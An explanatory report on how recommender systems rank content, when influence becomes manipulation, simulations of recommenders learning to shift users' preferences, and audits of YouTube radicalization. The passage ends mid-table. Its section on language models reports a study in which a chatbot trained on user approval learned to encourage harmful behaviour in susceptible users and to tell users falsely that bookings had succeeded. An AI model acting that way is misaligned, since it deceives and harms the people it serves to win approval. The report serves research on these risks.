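# How recommender systems amplify targeted persuasive content, and what harm this does

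## How a feed chooses what to show, and when influence becomes harmful

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. They build the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Advertising systems make similar predictions to decide which advertisement a person sees. Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

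The predictions come from records of behaviour, and people often look at things that they would not, on reflection, choose to spend time on. A system trained on such records may promote frightening or enraging material, or show a tempting offer to the person least able to resist it. Critics fear that this changes opinions, moods and decisions across whole populations. According to *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021), companies reply that they are meeting consumer demand, while some sceptics doubt that the tools work at all.

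Early recommenders tried to predict ratings, such as how many stars out of five a Netflix customer would give a film, and engineers judged them by the size of their errors. Companies later switched to predicting engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement is practical to use because a company learns at once whether a user tapped on a post. The company may care about revenue, or about keeping its users content for years, but it cannot trace either back to one post at one moment. An algorithmic feed orders posts by predicted engagement and often includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

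### From millions of posts to one list

Careful predictions about every available post would take too long, so platforms work in stages. Moderation software first removes or flags posts that break the rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user, a step that engineers call candidate generation. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives that figure for platforms in general, and Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* gives the same one for Facebook. A slower, more accurate model ranks the remaining posts by estimating how the user will respond to each. The last step, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole, for example by spreading out posts from an account that fills the top ten places. Companies also use re-ranking for business aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender design, lists diversity, fairness and monetization.

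The estimates are based on how similar users responded to similar posts. A user's age, location and followed accounts also help, especially when the user is new to the platform, but past behaviour soon matters more. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves a record of their responses to more than half a million videos.

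Many systems use these records to give each user and each post a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and treat a post near a user as a likely match. In a toy example of Narayanan's, two hidden dimensions, funny and informative, account for a whole table of users' reactions to videos. Real systems infer hundreds of such dimensions from the reactions alone, without anyone defining or naming them.

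Platforms train the next version of the model on how users respond to what they are shown. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on watching rather than thumbs-up buttons or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data. Engineers try to correct for distortions in these data. People pay more attention to items at the top of a feed, so a click there is weaker evidence of taste than a click further down. The data also cover only what the system has already shown, so platforms, notably TikTok, mix in unfamiliar items to test for new interests.

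Some companies are now merging the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports an experiment at the streaming service Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking steps, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. Scoring still plays a part, since that model learned to rank from the scores of a larger one. The Chinese company Tencent is working towards a single model that composes the whole list, but the ranking model described in *TGR* (2026) still scores each item.

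### The weighted score

The ranking model estimates separate probabilities that a user will like, reply to, or share a post. Sorting requires a single score per post, so feeds usually multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results.

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and w(like) is the weight the company gives a like. The model learns the probabilities from data, while people usually set the weights.

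In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from a certain user and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34. The feed ranks post B higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and its replies may come from a quarrel, which the formula does not take into account. The order depends on the weight given to replies, and post A would rank higher if that weight were below 2.4.

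Platforms also lower the scores of some kinds of content. A simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, which Brown reproduces, adds points for likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and deducts points for the probability that an item comes from a fake account, is low-quality news or is clickbait. Clickbait has a penalty weight of 10, so if a classifier gave post B a 2% chance of being clickbait, post B's score would drop by 0.20, to 0.14, just below post A's. Feeds therefore rank mostly, but not only, by engagement. The feed code that X (2026) published also combines predicted responses using weights, and advertising systems factor in the advertiser's bid.

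Facebook's experience suggests that the weights are hard to get right. In 2018 the company adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions", intended to favour friends and family over brands and media. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. But comments kept a high weight, and posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this change also backfired, but the leaked documents behind this history mostly stop in 2020 and don't show whether it did.

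### Three routes to influence

Ranking can influence people by favouring one kind of content for everyone, by matching content to a particular person's weak points, or by changing a person through repetition. The three can occur together, but each requires different evidence.

A high weight on replies lifts argumentative posts in every feed, without requiring any insight into readers' psychology. Publishers see which posts spread and make more like them. A former social media producer, whom Narayanan quotes on the methods of Fox News, recalled, "We would intentionally post content that would be divisive." The same logic explains advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that a picture counts as a success if 0.1% of viewers click, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, even if it disgusts the other 99.9%.

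Matching messages to people relies on differences between them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, point out that besides the biases everyone shares, each person has particular fears, hopes and money troubles, which digital records expose. They cite a Facebook strategy document, which an Australian newspaper made public in 2017, on detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. Microtargeting means using data about a person's traits or behaviour to choose which message they receive. A recommender can produce a similar result without anyone planning it. Some Black users of Netflix noticed film thumbnails that seemed to reflect their race, and the company replied that it did not ask customers about race. Both could be right, because the software can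 infer race, or something close to it, from patterns in viewing histories.

Recommender systems match posts to individual users rather badly. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to figures Narayanan gathered in 2023. He argues that recommenders are powerful in the aggregate, because they are good at finding what will appeal to a great many people and at finding, among millions, the small group receptive to a niche subject. This makes it hard to believe the popular idea that they can predict what each user wants, but even a low hit rate across a billion users reaches many susceptible people.

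Each choice a person makes online shapes the next set of suggestions, so small influences can build up over time. Alfano, Carter and Cheong, in *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* (2018), compare certain kinds of content to a star whose gravity draws in passing objects. A small pull brings an object nearer, where the next pull is stronger. In their example, a person who wants to read about alternative energy types "alt" into Google. The search box offers "alt right", the person follows the suggestion out of curiosity, and after two more videos on autoplay they are watching a clip from a white supremacist account. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations like this, each narrower or more extreme than the last. The example comes from searches in June 2017 and shows that the path existed, but not how many people took it or what they believed afterward. If what the system shows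 changes what a user wants, the result is a preference shift. A recommender trained to raise engagement over long periods could in principle learn to produce one.

### Persuasion, manipulation and seduction

Influence is neither good nor bad in itself. Susser and Grimaldi define it as intervening to change a person's beliefs, desires, emotions or behaviour, and they call it automated influence when machine learning tailors the intervention to individuals on a large scale. This covers apps that get people to take a walk as well as apps that get people to gamble. Whether the influence is morally acceptable depends, in their view, on how it works and whose interests it serves.

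Susser and colleagues classify ways of influencing people by how open they are. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can evaluate, while coercion leaves a person only one sensible option. In both cases the target normally knows what is going on. A manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions, whether by lying or by playing on guilt, desire or the urge to do as others do. Some nudges, which are changes to the setting of a choice that steer people without forbidding anything, are also manipulative. A nutrition label is not, because it informs people. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners do not notice, though Susser and colleagues allow that the benefit may justify it.

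This definition requires intent, so it fits ranking software poorly. A model can learn to show betting tips to a lonely person at midnight without intending anything, and its engineers may not know about the pattern. For feeds, it makes more sense to drop the intent requirement and define manipulation as influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses, usually without the person noticing, rather than by giving reasons.

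Even when a system clearly manipulates someone, it may be unclear how much harm it does. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation violates autonomy, a person's capacity to act for ends and reasons of their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that it does not necessarily do so. They imagine a self-improvement app that prompts its users to question every habit and social expectation. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She has thought it over and fully endorses her new life, so she meets the usual tests of autonomy. Yet the app seems to have influenced her illegitimately. Anyone who thinks Cordula is less free than she believes will resist the example. Either way, researchers need to test for a loss of autonomy, because calling an influence manipulative does not prove one.

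Seduction is harder to define. Susser and colleagues count tempting or seducing people as successful manipulation only while those people are unaware of the strategy. Alfano and colleagues describe seduction as a four-step process: the seducer claims to know what someone is thinking, the person agrees, the seducer proposes that they do something, and the person goes along. A feed acts as the seducer when its suggestions imply a claim about what the user thinks or wants. Seaver (2018), in *Captivating algorithms*, instead compares recommenders to traps, having found in fieldwork that their developers often describe their purpose as "hooking" people. "Algorithmic seduction" therefore has no settled technical meaning. Its most useful sense is the automated selection of content that draws a person into beliefs, moods or habits that they would not endorse on reflection. This does not require secrecy,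 since many people know that a feed is taking up their evening and keep scrolling.

The test of reflection comes from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish the craving away. Brown bases an account of authenticity on this distinction. In one sense, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse, and in another, when they understand what those desires are. Feeds do poorly by the first standard because behaviour is weak evidence of endorsement. If a user stops at a video for twelve seconds, the feed records the same watch time whether she enjoys such videos and wants more, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it with loathing, or looked up because her husband was talking to her.

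An experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown cites, offers some evidence for this argument. Participants could set limits on their smartphone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people evidently use their phones more than they would choose in advance. The experiment did not measure how much of the excess is due to ranking and how much to messages, games or boredom.

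### When tailoring serves the user

Without ranking, people would miss most of what they asked to see. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced its algorithm, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Meta likewise defends ranking on the grounds that most people have more in their feed than they could browse in one session. Recommenders are also good at serving interests too small to support a dedicated publication. Narayanan, a strong critic of optimising for engagement, notes that TikTok can find him videos about restaurants in Princeton, New Jersey, a town too small for its own food account. The chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it also favours accounts that already have a large following, and posts go viral just as unpredictably.

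People can be drawn to something without being harmed. Someone can spend a weekend on a novel, or on videos about restoring old clocks, and be glad they did. Recommendations can even help people find out what they want. Brown recounts the case of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting stories and music with lesbian themes. The suggestions prompted the question, and she answered it herself. As a warning, Brown also invents a character, Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a stream of conservative religious content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She wrongly infers that her own behaviour must be like a conservative's, and pulls away from her relatives. A feed that doesn't explain its choices can mislead people about themselves as easily as it can help them understand themselves.

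Susser and Grimaldi insist that whether a technique works is a separate question from whether it does harm. A highly effective reminder to take medicine may be unobjectionable, and an advertisement that persuades nobody can still annoy people, waste their time and make them distrust sellers in general.

### How researchers measure the effects

An audit tests a system from outside, using test accounts that imitate users or data that real users donate. It can establish exposure (what the system showed and to whom) and measure amplification, the extra visibility that ranking gives to content compared with a stated baseline. If a post reaches 340 people in the algorithmic feed and would have reached 200 in a chronological one, ranking has amplified it by 70%. But test accounts can't be used to measure how content affects people's opinions or moods.

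Researchers need a randomized experiment to show that a feed changes people. Users are assigned to different versions at random, so later differences between the groups can be attributed to the feed. Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. Most are short, and the length can matter. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Comparisons between users also miss any harm that spreads beyond the people in the test. If a feed rewards politicians for insults and they become ruder, people with the other feed hear the insults too, so the difference between the groups understates the feed's effect. Narayanan regards this as a limit in principle that longer experiments would not remove.

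Neither an audit nor an experiment can show harm on its own. An audit may show that a feed is full of grim videos that have no effect on viewers, and an experiment may show a change of opinion that the people affected would welcome. To establish harm, researchers also have to judge whether the outcome is bad for those people or for others, and often have to consider how the influence worked.

Political experiments often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, a voter who gives her own party 75 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 50 points. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 such voters to a new feed and only 600 keep using it. Among those 600 the gap narrows by 5 points on average, and among the other 400 it stays the same. If nothing changes in the control group, the intention-to-treat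 effect is a narrowing of 3 points. This effect is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not everyone complied. It is a fair estimate of the effect of offering the feed, and it is smaller than the effect on people who use it.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often restate a change as a fraction of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. If the gap among voters has an SD of 20 points, a narrowing of 3 points is an effect of 0.15 SD. If the gap follows a bell curve, that effect would move a voter from the middle of the population to a point where about 44% of people are less polarized and 56% are more polarized.

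## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A recommender can raise engagement by learning what people like, or by changing people so that they become easier to predict or please. The change can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards clicks over a long period will tend to favour any sequence of posts that makes users click more later, whatever else it does to them. Several research groups have reproduced this effect with simulated users since 2020. Their simulations show that it can occur under stated assumptions, but it is much less clear that real feeds and people meet them.

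### The next click and the next ten

Suppose a feed contains only moderate and extreme items. A user clicks moderate items with probability 0.5 and extreme items with probability 0.2. Each extreme item she sees has a 0.3 chance of converting her, and once converted she clicks extreme items with probability 0.9. A system built to maximize the chance of the next click always shows her moderate items, because she is more likely to click them, so she never changes.

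Now suppose the system always shows her extreme items. By the time she sees item number t, the chance that an earlier one has converted her is 1 − 0.7^(t−1), so the expected number of clicks on that item is

0.9 − 0.7 × 0.7^(t−1)

This gives 0.2 for the first item, 0.41 for the second and 0.56 for the third, which is already more than a moderate item gives. By the fifth item, the running total also exceeds the total for moderate items.

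| Items shown | Expected clicks, always moderate | Expected clicks, always extreme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions, can find this strategy of giving up early clicks to get more later. Engineers set how much later rewards count with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the next click counts. Over an endless sequence, the discounted clicks total 0.5/(1 − γ) for moderate items and 0.9/(1 − γ) − 0.7/(1 − 0.7γ) for extreme ones, so extreme items earn more whenever γ is above about 0.71.

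The result depends heavily on how easily people change. If each extreme item had a 3% chance of converting the user instead of 30%, showing ten of them would yield only about 2.9 clicks. The calculation would also be the same if the second kind of item were opera, in which case the user might be glad she had changed.

### Incentives that designers did not intend

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined how such an incentive can take effect by accident. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a news recommender can make its predictions more accurate by altering readers' interests, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call the incentive hidden if the algorithm does not learn to act on it, which should be the case for a system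 trained only on the next click.

They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A program trained to maximize only its score in the current round should defect every time, and ordinary learning programs almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often began to cooperate, giving up points now for points later, even though each program's own goal was still to maximize only its score in the current round.

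In their simulated news service, showing an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers with little interest in the top article used the service less. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. One type of reader typically came to dominate. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these shifts into the simulation; their finding is that the training method made them larger. They also tried moving each program to a different group of users before it could benefit from having changed the last one. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

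The finding matters for companies that believe they optimize only for the next click. If a company tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users, it is manually applying a weak form of the same selection.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to show simulated users 30 political articles in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. Drawing on research in which exposure to the other side hardened people's views, they made partisan users more likely to click their own side's articles each time they saw an opposing one. With left-wing users, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions, then show them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed left-wing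 articles to these users, whom it had made more partisan. It treated right-wing users the same way, with the sources reversed. The centrist user, whom the simulation did not allow to polarize, got suitable articles.

A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten articles and then recommended only the most-clicked source, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarizing routine even though a safer one got nearly as many clicks. The result is also mildly reassuring, since a company in that position would lose little by ruling the polarizing routine out.

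### Penalizing changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies forecast how a new recommender would change its users before launching it. In their simulation, each user's preferences and each item are directions in a space, and users value an item more the more closely it aligns with their preferences. Users mostly choose items they value, with some randomness, and their preferences drift towards ones they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices less random in certain parts of the space, so a recommender could gain by moving users' preferences there.

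To forecast the drift in users' preferences, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's current preferences from past choices and predicts the next choice from that estimate. To test a new recommender, they had it offer items, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added that choice to the history and repeated the process. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but a somewhat wrong assumption made the results only slightly worse in their tests.

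A penalty also needs a baseline, a set of preferences to compare the changed ones with. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, the preferences the user started with and those the same user would have developed with a feed that picked items at random. Their training score added together the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences and under each baseline. An item that only the changed user would like scores well under the current preferences but badly under both baselines.

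| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but with items that users would earlier have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the next-choice system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. Training against the neural network instead of the simulated users themselves gave similar results, which matters because a real company could not observe preferences directly. The next-choice system pushed users in the same direction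 as the long-horizon one, though less far, so a short horizon does not guarantee that preferences stay the same.

The harder problem is deciding which changes are bad. If the baseline is a user's initial preferences, the method penalizes a feed for introducing a teenager to chess. A random feed is also an odd baseline, because it depends on what content the platform carries and itself changes people. Carroll and colleagues present their baselines as changes they are fairly willing to trust, and accept that the method will penalize some harmless ones.

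Later work has not settled the question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences can change, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make a system too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much change can occur in any one step and over a whole period. These limits would catch sudden, large shifts, but they would also restrict a system that helped someone lose interest in gambling. The paper also acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

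### When only a few users are susceptible

Average effects can conceal harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with language models, the technology behind chatbots, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a model on simulated users' approval or disapproval of its replies, much as platforms retrain recommenders on clicks. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training, and before the new training almost all its replies were unproblematic in most of the tests.

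In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Susceptible users approved of encouragement, and the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else sound advice, because tailored replies can earn more approval. With 1,000 such users, giving everyone sound advice would earn 980 approvals, while tailored replies could earn all 1,000. The user descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target susceptible users when the researchers removed those hints and left other differences in place.

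The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful replies. Removing harmful conversations from the data with a second model helped in some settings. In a flight-booking task, however, the chatbot had learned to tell users falsely that their bookings had succeeded, and after filtering it learned to talk them out of booking. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An audit of a feed could miss a similar pattern if none of its test accounts resembled a susceptible person.

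This kind of targeting does not require long-term planning. Rewarding immediate approval is enough when the person enjoys the reply now and suffers later. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm. But language models played all the users and the researchers chose the 2% figure, so the experiment does not estimate how many real people are susceptible.

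### More extreme news without any planning

A ranking can also push people towards extreme material without predicting anything. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how 432 people in the United States used a ranked list of ten news articles. Participants preferred articles near the top and articles from their own side. About half of those with extreme views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

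The researchers put these habits into a simulation in which articles gained popularity as users arrived one after another. In one version, everybody saw the same list and each click added one point. In the other, a like or share added another 100 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing users had separate lists. Then 1,534 new participants used both kinds of ranking, and their choices updated the lists for later participants. With separate lists and the bonus for likes and shares, left- and right-leaning participants both clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side. Clicks on centrist articles fell by 15–20%. The simulation had closely predicted the pattern of clicks, with a correlation of 0.97.

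The most committed users pushed extreme articles higher up their side's list, where more moderate people were more likely to click them. This could happen without anyone's tastes changing, so a rise in extreme consumption alone does not show that preferences shifted. The experiment is a limited guide to real feeds because participants were paid, had to click exactly one article, and chose among reports of a single event. The bonus for likes and shares was also very large, and the live test did not distinguish its effect from that of the separate lists. Three runs per topic and setting were too few to compare statistically, so the significance tests relied on individual clicks or groups of clicks. D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

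### How far ahead real feeds optimize

Some feeds in use do optimize over long periods. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Each time a user requests more videos, the system chooses eight of the weights in the ranking score, and its training favours choices that bring the user back sooner. It discounts future visits by a factor of 0.95, so a return several visits away still counts substantially. After about 100 days, people with this system opened the app 0.45% more often than people with the earlier method, and Kuaishou launched it fully.

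Kuaishou's system therefore meets one condition of the argument. However, it adjusts only eight weights and does not plan a sequence of particular videos, and its record of specific videos covers only the user's last three requests. With these limits, an elaborate routine like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans found would be hard to learn, although a cruder one might not be.

Other companies use a shorter-term substitute for return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for collecting images, rewards a recommendation for what the user does later in the same session, such as saving or downloading related images. Pinterest does this because return visits are too rare and too delayed to make a good training signal. Its engineers call this chain of related images a "rabbit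 hole", but they don't mean that the content becomes more extreme. They chose the signal partly because users tend to return sooner after longer sessions, though this correlation may exist only because keener users do both. The company now uses these rewards in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

Another Pinterest system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), predicts whether people will return to images they have saved. In a two-month trial with about 12 million users in each group, it raised clicks on previously saved images by 0.95–1.42%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the earlier step of finding candidate items and optimizes over a whole session, but tests the method on recorded data. The horizons of these systems range from one session to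 a series of visits. The measured gains are small, and none of the tests recorded whether users' preferences had changed.

### Simulated users and real people

The simulated users are much simpler than people. The user in the worked example never resists or changes back. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people chose what to watch or read taking into account what the system would recommend next, and psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. Both behaviors would reduce the reward for converting someone. In the example, always showing extreme items is not worthwhile at any horizon if a converted user has more than a 40% chance of changing back before each new item. But real people may be easier to influence in some respects, since a post can change their beliefs about the world as well as their taste in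 posts.

A large field experiment illustrates how hard it is to tell a changed taste from a newly discovered one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Among 200,000 users, half of them eligible for the boost, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75%. It was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended, although each person had received at most one boosted video.

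Luo and colleagues argue that the videos revealed an existing appetite for entertainment that the feed had been undersupplying. Their evidence is that the feed afterwards recommended more from categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos. Games gained the most, with a lasting 3.9% rise in their share of recommendations, compared with 0.6% for celebrity entertainment itself. But viewers also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. This could mean that the feed got better at matching videos to viewers within categories, or that viewers became more willing to watch in general. The researchers cannot fully exclude the second explanation, so even with random assignment and detailed records, clicks alone could not establish whether the feed had created the taste or only uncovered it.

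No published experiment on a live platform appears to have isolated the full mechanism by which a recommender learns to change its users. Such an experiment would need to randomly assign people to feeds that differ only in how far ahead the recommender is trained to optimize, follow them for months, and measure their preferences by something other than clicks. It would also have to show that the system chose certain posts because of their later effect on the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans define this by comparing what the system learned with what it would have learned if recommendations had no influence on preferences, and no platform can run that comparison on real people.

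Platform policies and short observation periods also constrain experiments with real users, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes. Platforms usually train one model on everyone's data, so a change in one group's behaviour can alter the recommendations the other group receives. Trying to convert people to extreme material would be unethical. A company could still test part of the argument with Carroll and colleagues' method. It would forecast how users' choices would drift under a new ranking rule, apply the rule to a random group and check whether their choices drift as predicted.

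## YouTube recommendations and political radicalization

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She reported that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton videos to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. She argued that recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extreme material they had not looked for. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates this rabbit-hole claim from the weaker filter-bubble claim, that viewers mostly get videos from the side they already favour.

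Several facts made the stronger claim plausible. YouTube trained its recommender on viewing time. About 70% of what people watched came from recommendations, and the top one usually played automatically, as Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues noted in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022). Political YouTubers also appeared on each other's channels. For example, the podcast host Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who also debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A viewer could get from Rogan to Spencer in two steps, and a recommender that suggests what similar people have watched would tend to pick up such links.

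### What YouTube offered

The first large audit, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), looked for these paths using 330,925 videos from 349 channels. It focused mainly on three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" entertains white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "alt-right" promotes them openly.

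Between May and July 2019 the researchers gathered more than 2 million video recommendations and 10,000 channel recommendations, then simulated users who followed them. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels. Alt-right videos were reachable only through channel recommendations, which autoplay does not follow.

The same team traced people through 72 million comments. About half of those who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on the two milder groups, and a significant share of alt-right commenters had started with those groups. People were therefore moving in the direction Tufekci feared. The comments do not show why. A recommendation, a friend's link or a guest appearance could have led them there.

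Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues estimated that about 5% of recommendation paths in this audit led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with 16% in another audit by Ledwich and Zaitsev. The simulated viewers in both audits had no watch history, so neither audit tested personalized recommendations.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) tested how YouTube's recommendations respond to a user's watch history. They ran 100,000 automated browsers, known as sock puppets, each of which built a watch history by playing 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece. Each browser then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps. To place a video politically, the researchers counted the left-wing and right-wing public figures followed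 by the people who had tweeted it.

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

Slant scores run from −1 to +1. If the people who shared a video follow 30 left-wing figures and 90 right-wing ones, its score is 0.5.

The audit found a clear filter bubble. The first homepage recommendation was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing accounts and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. The audit found much less evidence of a rabbit hole. Among videos on the account's own side, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right. An earlier version of the paper described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", but the published version reports no meaningful increase in extremity.

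The share of recommendations pointing to channels that earlier studies had classed as politically problematic did rise, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. A small share can reach many accounts because a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a 33% chance of at least one. The researchers' lists of 4,150 problematic channels included socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones, so 2.5% overstates the share that most people would call extremist.

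### What people watched

Unlike the sock puppets, people don't accept every recommendation. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) draws on the browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The audience for far-right videos was small and shrank slightly over the period, though its total viewing time grew slightly. People's choices did not become more extreme within a sitting. However, the histories contain only the pages people opened, not the recommendations they ignored.

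For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log their visits and save the recommendations beside each YouTube video between July and December 2020. The researchers sorted political channels into mainstream, "alternative" (roughly, anti-woke commentators) and extremist. Only 6.1% of participants watched any extremist channel, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels.

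Most of these viewers already held resentful attitudes. Many participants had answered questions in 2018 that measured hostile sexism, a form of resentment towards women. Chen and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a person with the lowest score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week and a person with the highest score for 383 minutes. The plausible range for the second figure is wide, from 76 to 1,933 minutes. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. About half of all visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, such as from links on other social media.

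To count rabbit holes, the researchers applied four conditions in turn.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
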